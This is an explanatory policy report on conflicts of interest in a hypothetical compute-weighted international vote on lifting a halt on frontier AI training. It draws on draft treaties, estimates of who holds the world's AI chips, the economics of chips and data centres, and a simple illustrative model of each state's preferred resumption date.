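# Conflict of interest when compute-rich states vote on resuming AI training

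## What is a compute-weighted vote on resuming AI training?

A compute-weighted vote on resuming AI training is a hypothetical way to decide whether to lift an international ban on the largest AI training runs. Each state that had joined the ban would have a vote weighted by its share of the world's AI computing power, or compute. No such ban exists, but researchers have published a full draft of one, and others have published a plan for joint AI development in which votes are allocated by shareholding. Estimates of where the world's AI chips end up are good enough to work out roughly who would win.

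Developers train a modern AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) until it performs well. A halt is an international agreement that forbids training above a set scale. People could still use existing models and carry out smaller training runs. Resumption means lifting the halt or raising its limit to allow larger training runs, and could happen in one step or many.

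The draft ban dates from November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip, and 10²⁴ is a million billion billion.) Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10²² would need neither. Further training of existing models, called post-training here, would have a tighter cap of 10²³ FLOP. Developers have released many of those models to the public and nobody can recall them, but states can still stop people from modifying them heavily.

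These limits are below the state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. An early vote on resumption might therefore only concern a return to a scale that companies had already reached. Even that may not be harmless, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing.

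A resumption is too early if it happens while further delay would still do the world more good than harm. Delay gives researchers time to learn how to control more capable systems, and governments time to prepare for misuse and unemployment. But a halt also has drawbacks for as long as it lasts. Scher and colleagues concede that theirs gives up useful AI capabilities, burdens industry and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more year of halt would cut the chance of a catastrophe after resumption from 10% to 7%. That reduction would outweigh almost any benefit the world could forgo in a year. If the extra year would cut the chance only from 1% to 0.999%, the forgone benefits might well outweigh the reduction in risk.

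Nobody knows the best date for the world to resume training, and there are risks both in resuming too early and in waiting too long. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. They also warn that, during a long pause, leaders may come to fear that a covert project will build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) despite the agreement. Leaders may then weigh that risk against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Because the best date is so uncertain, a state that wants to resume earlier for private reasons will usually be able to find a respectable argument for it.

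### Why compute is the usual yardstick

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they settle for limiting computing because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, whereas anyone with access to the chips and the code can count operations. Chips are also convenient to inspect because they are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and very few companies produce them. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

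"Compute" refers to two quantities here. FLOP measure how much calculation a training run uses, and H100-equivalents measure how much calculating capacity someone has, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and, at the same rate, about two years for a run of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would therefore have states move every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents into declared facilities, so that any cluster left outside would be too slow for an illegal run to be practical.

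A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run at the legal limit would match one that had previously needed nine times as much computing. A halt that restricted only the scale of training would therefore loosen without a vote, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods. States voting on a higher limit would also have to consider what capability it would allow with the algorithms available at the time.

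This explains why a treaty would count chips, but not why a state with more chips should have more votes. The agreements drafted so far use other voting rules.

### Who decides in the published drafts

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives power to an Executive Council, which initially has two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. The Council decides by consensus, so a proposed change does not happen if the members fail to agree. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, reviews training runs and updates technical definitions, and each Council member can veto any of the body's decisions.

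Training could resume in two ways under this structure. The technical body can modify the training limits, so it could raise the 10²⁴ cap unless Washington or Beijing vetoed the change. Anything more fundamental would require the Council to amend the agreement, and MIRI specifies consensus for that too. Both governments would have to approve an amendment, whereas a technical revision can go ahead if neither vetoes it. A government that would hesitate to sign a resumption might find it easier to let one through. On either route, each of the two states can keep the halt in place against the other's wishes.

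The draft's emergency procedure lets the technical body's Director-General change a limit immediately when inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The procedure would most obviously be used to tighten a limit after a surprise. The technical body may also authorise specific runs above the cap for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, again subject to veto. A compute-rich state (one with a large share of the world's AI compute on its territory or under its companies' control) could press for generous exemptions long before it called for a general resumption.

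Scher and colleagues suggest some relaxation conditions, under which the limits may rise, but leave the details open. The suggestions include a field of alignment research with a record of success going back years, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. (Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) They also include strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project. In this draft, the two governments that lead in AI make the final judgment on whether such conditions have been met.

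A different kind of proposal allocates votes by shareholding. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The members would be the United States and eight founding partners: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan would restrict training rather than halt it. Members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, without the project's approval.

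Votes in the project follow equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale to further members and to companies. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share, which the United States could barely reach with the support of all the other founders (52% plus 15% is 67%). The summary at the head of the note also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, or six governments out of nine. The draft treaty text at the end omits this condition. Without it, the United States could get the extra votes it needs from outside investors and ignore most of its founding partners.

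The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and how to amend the treaty, but not whether to approve a large training run or change the 10²⁷ limit. On a plain reading, then, the decision closest to a resumption would need only a simple majority, and the United States could make it alone, within whatever scaling policy a two-thirds majority had already adopted. Companies may buy equity but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise from 52% to about 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. Forethought's author describes the note as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong, so this is probably an oversight. Still, it shows how easily a weighted system can give a state more control than its stated share suggests.

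Neither document proposes weighting votes on resumption by compute. A compute-weighted vote would combine the kind of halt that Scher and colleagues describe with the kind of voting that Forethought describes, but allocate votes by chips instead of shares. Someone might propose it because both plans already take bargaining power into account. Scher and colleagues give the Council seats to the two states without which no agreement could work. Forethought's author admits that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but defends this by arguing that the United States would not accept less influence. Weighting votes by compute would put that bargaining power into a formula that applies to everyone. The formula could use the registers of large chip clusters that Scher and colleagues would have every party file and update at least every 90 days.

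### Who holds the compute

The newest estimate of national shares comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Based on customs records, it reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

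These percentages are shares of deliveries over almost five years, not shares of votes, which no agreement has allotted. They also don't show exactly which chips are running today, since some of those delivered in 2022 have failed or gone out of service and others may have crossed a border again. The difference is probably modest because so much of the total is new. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At a steady rate of 2.5, the latest twelve months account for roughly three-fifths of everything delivered so far.

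The American share also seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that summarizes Epoch AI's findings, puts the American share of each year's new compute at 60% to 63% in 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. These yearly figures deserve some caution because they are secondhand and the publisher is enthusiastic about American technology stocks. If they are right, the cumulative share will gradually rise above 72% for as long as the pattern lasts.

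Deciding which chips belong to which state is harder, because private companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The similarity to the 72% figure, which counts chips by destination, is a coincidence. Assigning chips to the owner's home country would probably give the United States a weight well above 72%, because the country would be credited with those five companies' data centres abroad and the chips of every other American owner. Assigning chips to the developers that use them would give another distribution, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Liu and Turobov (2026) make the more basic point in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations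 is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

China's share is uncertain for all of these reasons and also because some of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be around a third of all Chinese compute. That estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also includes chips abroad that Chinese users reach over the internet, and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Its author is confident of that number only to within a factor of ten. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese developer rents could plausibly add to the voting weight of any of the three states, and negotiators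 would have to pick one.

### Counting the votes

Taken at face value, the figures give the United States 72 votes, China 10 and all other states 18 combined. The halt is assumed to stay in force unless a proposal to resume reaches the quota, the share of total voting weight needed to pass a decision. Expiry dates and rights of withdrawal would change this assumption and much else. The results at four quotas are as follows.

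| Quota for resumption | Can the United States pass it alone? | What the United States needs from others | Who can block it against American wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Two-thirds | Yes | Nothing | Nobody |
| 75% | No, 3 votes short | Any 3 votes | China and the others, if they lose fewer than 3 of their 28 votes |
| 85% | No, 13 votes short | Any 13 votes | Any group with more than 15 votes |

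At the two lower quotas, the United States decides the vote alone, even if every other member objects. Its share of the vote exceeds the two-thirds requirement by five percentage points, so that requirement doesn't protect minorities here as it would in most assemblies.

At a 75% threshold, the United States, with 72 votes, needs a partner to pass a resumption. China's 10 votes are more than enough, and so are any 3 of the other 18. China and nearly all the remaining states would have to vote together to block a resumption, and the United States would only have to win over one or two of them to pass it. The other states could not block it without China, because the United States and China together have 82 votes.

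With an 85% quota, the United States and China together would fall 3 votes short, so they could not resume training if every other state opposed it. China would still have no veto of its own, because the United States and the other states would have 90 votes, 18 of them from the other states. To block a resumption, China would need more than 5 additional votes from other states. It could block one alone only if the quota were above 90%.

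No quota on this list lets a resumption pass without the United States, because all the other states together have only 28 votes. The United States could therefore always keep the halt in place. Under the consensus rule of Scher and colleagues, China has the same power to refuse, but compute weights would take that power away at every quota in the table. It is hard to see why Beijing would sign a halt that Washington could end over its objection, and Scher and colleagues consider an agreement unworkable unless both countries are party to it.

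The results also depend on when compute is counted. Suppose the American weight rose to 78, the newsletter's figure for new compute in early 2026, while China stayed at 10 and the others fell to 12. The United States would then meet a 75% quota alone. With an 85% quota, the United States and China would have 88 together, and the rest of the world could no longer block a vote they both supported. Drafters would have to decide whether to fix the weights at signature or recount them before each vote. Regular recounts would give every member a reason to keep buying chips during the halt.

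The objection is that the state with most of the votes would also get a large part of the gain from resuming, because its idle chips would be used again and bring in revenue, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. It would therefore tend to vote to resume while further delay would still do the world more good than harm.

Defenders of compute weights can reply that the states with the most chips could also do the most harm with their training runs, including to their own citizens. On this view, those states have the strongest reason to be certain that resuming is safe, so they can be trusted with the decision.

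## What do compute-rich states gain or lose when training resumes?

When training resumes, the money goes first to the companies that own the chips, the developers that train models on them, and the shareholders of both. A government benefits indirectly, through taxes, jobs, household savings and the financial health of an industry that has borrowed heavily. It may also gain a military or diplomatic advantage over its rivals. These gains are probably smaller than they first appear, because people could still run existing models (inference) during a halt on training. The state with the most chips may also have its own reasons to want the halt to last.

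### Chips and data centres

AI chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI figure of 49% a year since 2023. At those rates, computing power that costs $100 today would cost between $45 and $59 in two years. Older chips may lose value even faster when used for inference. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an Epoch AI estimate that one of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips can do the inference work of eight older H200s. In a check with one real model, though, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated.

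Chips age at this rate with or without a halt. A halt costs their owner the income from training during the years when the chips are still competitive, and a later resumption does not bring that income back. So even an owner who is sure that training will eventually resume wants it to resume soon.

Data centres add to the pressure because most of their cost is paid before they open. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Worldwide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP. Much of it comes from the five American technology companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of that compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. In June 2026 the five companies'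 investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. The largest cloud companies issued more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times.

A government has a stake in resuming training partly because a long halt could hurt its economy. Companies could cancel data centres, which would eliminate construction jobs and equipment orders, and lenders could be left with bad debts. A finance ministry would worry about these losses even if it had no interest in AI.

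AI companies have made spending commitments years in advance. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some of these agreements are conditional, so the total may be lower. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it computing power, so they would also be hurt if it could not pay.

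### How much compute would stand idle?

Most of these chips would keep running during a halt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. Its median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, for a total of 6.13 million. Assuming chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the time, so the five developers used about 38%. Much of the rest probably served smaller developers, openly released models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

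Only part of the 6.13 million went into making new models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D, which covers both research and training. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to training, research and its own use of Claude. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the large training runs that produce released models at 9.6% of R&D compute spending for OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest pays for experiments, generating training data and models that are never released.

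How much compute sits idle therefore depends on whether a halt stops only the final runs or also the research leading up to them. Applying these shares to all five developers gives a rough range.

| What the halt stops | Share of the five developers' compute | Idle H100-equivalents | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only, low estimate | 5% (10% of one half) | 0.3 million | 2% |
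| Final runs only, high estimate | 15% (23% of 66%) | 0.9 million | 6% |
| All R&D, at OpenAI's 2025 split | 50% | 3.1 million | 19% |
| All R&D, at Anthropic's 2026 split | 66% | 4.0 million | 25% |

The top of the range would be about a third if chips took six months to install, because the world would then have had only 12 million in operation. The estimate leaves out training by every other developer, which makes it too low. It also counts Anthropic's own use of Claude as R&D, which makes the last row too high because a halt would permit that use. The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research, so its effect would probably be closer to the last two rows, at around a fifth of the world's compute. A loose check is Deloitte's forecast, reported by Banyan Hill, that inference will use about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. That would leave about a third for all training, including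 small runs that would stay lawful.

Even that fifth might not stay idle for long, since developers could use the chips to serve more customers. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeds its available compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. By April 2026, the price of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48% in a few months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

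If the five developers all split their compute evenly between R&D and inference, as OpenAI does, moving every R&D chip to inference would double their capacity to serve customers. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, or doubled about every six months. If demand kept growing at close to that pace, customers could absorb the extra capacity within a year or so, though at lower prices. But demand has grown partly because models keep improving. If it levelled off once they stopped, the chips would be hard to rent out at an attractive price. Training has not been halted before, so there is no precedent for how demand would respond.

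When training resumes, owners gain the difference between what their chips earn in training and in inference, plus any future growth that depends on better models.

### Revenue, share prices and savings

In the short run, a halt might make the leading developers more profitable. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 but made an operating loss of $693 million, after spending at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Without that spending, and with the same revenue, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. Its revenue could plausibly stay steady for a while, because the halt would also stop its competitors from training better models. The government could then collect more tax on profits, which a loss-making company barely pays.

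Share prices would probably fall anyway. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* puts Anthropic's reported value at its planned stock market listing at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or roughly 33 to 43 times its annual revenue at the mid-2026 pace. Investors would pay that much only if they expected enormous growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A strict halt would forbid much of that plan.

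Losses on shares affect a government through its voters' savings, since pension funds and index funds hold the largest listed companies. Savers in states with few chips would also have a stake in resumption, because Anthropic planned to offer its shares in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of the European Union. China's financial stake is much smaller for now. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

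Companies can press a government by telling it that a rival will win. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium on AI, and that companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reports his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Companies can also propose the rules. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By November, Amodei (2026) could cite a White House accord that advocated similar steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither case proves that a company changed a politician's mind, but both show how easily industry and government can come to make similar arguments.

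The companies disagree about whether to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted Amodei's call to do so, according to The Brussels Times. However, the main chip owners would probably have similar interests in a vote on resumption, and five companies can organise far more easily than the people around the world whom a catastrophe would harm. The companies' interests also don't always match those of American voters. The same article cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A government could therefore vote to resume training for its companies' sake even if most of its citizens would rather wait.

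### How a halt can freeze a lead

Military and diplomatic advantage would reach the state more directly. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump, who opposes slowing down, has said "whoever wins AI wins". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If he is right, resuming training would bring a strategic gain only to a state whose lead was large and lasted long enough to produce more than better software.

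The American lead in models may not be large. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models.

A state with a small and shrinking lead has a reason to halt training while it is still ahead. A halt would forbid its rival from training a model that would catch up, while the leader could continue to run and sell the best models. The leader would also accumulate most of the new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The United States could therefore come out of a long halt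 with a bigger hardware advantage than it had going in. If votes were weighted by compute, it could also choose when the halt ended.

How well a pause preserves a state's lead depends on the terms. If the training limit were higher than the follower's models but lower than the leader's, the follower could lawfully train up to the limit and shrink the lead. It could also narrow the gap by improving its algorithms or by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). A state that wanted to freeze its lead would therefore favor a low limit, tight controls on research and some way to stop distillation.

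Amodei's September essay drew this suspicion even though he had not proposed a halt. By "pacing the frontier" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators check it. But he wrote that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown, and he also called for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese distillation, which would make it harder for China to catch up during one. The Brussels Times article observes that a slowdown limited to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, whereas one that also bound China would keep the United States ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about commercial advantage, noting that Anthropic was ahead of the other companies and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

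China's Foreign Ministry called the essay fearmongering, and the Global Times called it a Cold War script. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the newspaper that anyone who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that some countries use their accumulated advantages in AI to restrict others' access to advanced technology, according to the Washington Post, as relayed by the Russian-language outlet The Insider in *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

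The official reaction was harsher than opinion in the wider Chinese AI community. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that official criticism was mostly about how Amodei described China and only lightly touched on pacing itself. Outside government, they find considerable scepticism about his motives and about whether the plan could work, but little outright rejection. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in pacing as a response to growing risks.

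The suspicion is a reasonable reading of the plan, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why he wants to slow down. He gives detailed safety reasons, and in his second essay he says that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He would hardly say that if he wanted to stop the race. Washington also showed no interest in a freeze. An incentive to freeze the lead could appear during a halt, but there is little sign yet that it guides American policy.

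### Which way each state's interest points

Whether the United States would want a halt to end depends on what it expects to happen to its lead. If it expected training to widen that lead, it would want to resume. If its lead in models were shrinking while its lead in chips grew, it could gain by waiting. It would again want to resume if it began to suspect a covert Chinese project, if its lead in chips started to shrink, or if a halt threatened to bankrupt heavily indebted companies.

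China, in second place, has the opposite incentives to the United States. It has a reason to resume if it is catching up, and The Brussels Times gives reasons to think it is: the gap in models is narrowing, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. A ceiling would stop China just as these advantages began to count. But if Epoch AI's projections for Huawei are right, China will fall further behind in chips, and a halt would then protect it from a rival with far more hardware. A promise to relax export controls during the halt could also protect China, which could use the time to build up its own stock of chips.

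States that produce chips or chipmaking equipment, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, earn money when customers buy new hardware, and much less from hardware already sold. Epoch AI estimates that memory alone accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, which matters a great deal to South Korea, a major memory producer. These states would want training to resume if a halt cut orders. If inference took up the spare capacity and orders kept growing, they could be nearly indifferent and might prefer the safer course of keeping the halt. If votes were weighted by compute, they would have few, because most of the chips they help make go to other countries. But they have other leverage, since no one can expand computing capacity without their products.

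States with few chips have the least to gain from an early resumption and would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so their interests favour a longer halt. European conduct is consistent with this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing in September 2026, and eight EU member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Cheap access to better models could change the position of states with few chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, charges $0.14 per million input tokens for one of its models, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If better models became available that cheaply soon after a resumption, these states would share in the gains and have more reason to vote for it. They would also have less reason to support a long halt if they thought the two leading powers were using it to entrench their own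 positions.

### When a national interest becomes a conflict of interest

All these states would have an interest in the result, but that alone is no reason to distrust their votes, since governments are supposed to look after their own people. An interest becomes a conflict of interest only if the gain goes mainly to the voting state while others share the risk. A state has a conflict to the extent that its share of the world's gain from resumption (its benefit share) exceeds its share of the world's loss from a catastrophe (its harm share).

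Many states would share the risk in most cases that worry researchers. Amodei fears that a future swarm of AI agents could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would spread beyond the state that had voted to allow the training run.

The gains vary more in how widely they are shared. If resumption led to new medicines that every country could buy at cost, the benefit would be spread about as widely as the risk, and a state that voted to resume for that reason would be acting on an ordinary national interest. Company profits are less widely shared. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, although foreign customers also benefit from what they buy and foreign shareholders own part of the profit. Strategic advantage is the clearest case of a private gain,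 because one state's lead is another's disadvantage and the world as a whole gains nothing from it.

A lead frozen by a halt meets the same test, but it biases the vote toward keeping the halt. Only the leader would benefit from the protected position, while everyone would go without the medicines and growth that safe training could bring. A compute-rich state could therefore keep a halt too long as well as end it too soon. Both temptations could exist within one government. The US Treasury might want training to resume to rescue indebted companies, while the Pentagon might prefer a halt that stops China from catching up.

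## How does a larger stake lead to an earlier vote to resume?

How far a conflict of interest moves a state's vote depends on the state's shares of the benefit and harm, and on how quickly the risk of resuming falls. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests treating the most important signatories as rational actors with beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, but describes their reasoning only in words. The small model below, which is original to this report, illustrates that reasoning with invented figures.

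### The best date for the world and for one state

Suppose states stop training today and resume after t years. Resuming carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, r(t), which safety research lowers by the same proportion every year:

r(t) = r₀ · e^(−kt)

Here r₀ is the risk of resuming at once and k is the rate at which it falls. Each year of halt costs the world G, the benefit that better AI would have brought that year, and a catastrophe costs it L. If states resume at year t, the world's expected cost is

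G·t + r(t)·L

One more year of waiting adds G to the first term and subtracts roughly k·r(t)·L from the second. Waiting is worthwhile until the two amounts are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to G/(kL).

In the example, r₀ is 10% and k is 0.2, so the risk halves about every three and a half years. Gains and losses are measured in years of world gain, so G is 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 such years. The world should then resume when the risk falls to 0.5%, after 15.0 years.

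A single state counts only its own share of the benefit, b, and of the harm, h, so it minimises b·G·t + r(t)·h·L. The same calculation shows that it accepts b/h times the risk that is best for the world and wants to resume (1/k)·ln(b/h) years earlier, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of b/h therefore brings its vote forward by the time the risk takes to halve.

| Voter | Votes | Benefit share b | Harm share h | Risk it accepts | Date it prefers |
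|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% | Year 6.9 |
| B | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5% | Year 15.0 |
| C (all others) | 18 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21% | Year 19.2 |

The votes match the American, Chinese and remaining shares of the world's compute, but the benefit and harm shares are not estimates for any country. A's ratio of 5 makes it vote about eight years too early. Resuming at A's preferred date instead of year 15.0 leaves A better off by about 2.0 years of world gain and the others worse off by about 14. C bears 11.6 of that loss, because it has most of the harm and the risk is five times as high at the earlier date.

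### Which date wins the vote

Each voter's expected cost falls until its preferred date and rises after it. If everyone votes sincerely, each voter therefore opposes resumption before that date and supports it from then on. The halt ends as soon as the supporters' combined voting weight reaches the quota.

| Quota | Halt ends | Supporters | Cost to the world compared with year 15.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
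| Two-thirds | Year 6.9 | A (72 votes) | 12.0 |
| 75% | Year 15.0 | A and B (82 votes) | 0 |
| 85% | Year 19.2 | A, B and C (100 votes) | 1.4 |

The 75% quota produces the best date only because B's shares of the benefit and the harm happen to be equal. A and B could also strike a bargain to resume earlier. Together they hold 70% of the gain and 30% of the harm, so the pair would do best by resuming at year 10.7. If the date moved there from year 15.0, A would gain about 1.5, B would lose about 0.5 and C would lose 3.4. A could compensate B in full, perhaps with cheap chips or access to models, and keep most of its gain. C is also unlikely to vote as a bloc. A needs only three more votes at this quota, and if a few of C's members had stakes like A's, they could supply those votes at year 6.9.

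At 85% the halt lasts four years too long, but the world loses far less from this than from ending it too early. Part of the difference arises because the early date is further from the best one, but resuming eight years early still loses the world about three times as much as resuming eight years late (12 against 4). Each extra year of waiting loses at most one year's gain, whereas each year taken off the halt adds more risk than the one before. On these numbers, a drafter who can't set the halt to end on the best date should choose a later date over an earlier one.

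### A catastrophe that kills everyone

The risk of human extinction would not align all the votes, even though no government could escape it. Suppose extinction multiplies L by ten. The best date for the world moves from year 15.0 to year 26.5, and A's moves from year 6.9 to year 18.4. Everyone becomes more cautious, but A still votes to resume about eight years before the world's best date, because the gap depends only on k and b/h.

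If every life counts equally, a state's share of the harm from extinction is its share of the world's population, which is about 4% for the United States. A state with 4% of the harm and half of the gain would have a gain-to-harm ratio of 12.5 and would vote to resume more than twelve years early. A catastrophe that mainly wrecked digital economies would give a rich state a larger share of the harm and so a smaller bias. The bias disappears only when a state's share of the gain, b, equals its share of the harm, h. When everyone stands to lose the same amount, this requires that everyone also stand to gain the same amount.

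*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds a similar gap between individuals and humanity. It finds that a risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. A voter that wants to survive will still accept risk up to the point where its own losses balance its own gains.

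### Why states with few chips may wait too long

C collects 30% of the gain and bears 70% of the harm, so it would make the opposite mistake and keep the halt for about four years after further delay had stopped benefiting the world. Finke warns that companies with money at stake will push to satisfy a condition for relaxing an agreement, whatever the condition's intent, and that other actors may spend resources to keep an agreement in place after safe and beneficial development has become possible.

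The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that poor states would want to wait. It models the same trade-off between falling risk and the harm of delay, but measures that harm mostly in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, then launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. When the model allows for safety progress, the best delay in most of the paper's cases is a few years at most.

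Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an early launch because they have less to lose from it and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people can still expect fewer remaining years on average. If AI's main benefit were longer and healthier lives for everyone, C's benefit share would be close to its share of the population. Raising C's benefit share from 0.3 to 0.7 would move its vote to year 15.0 and remove its bias.

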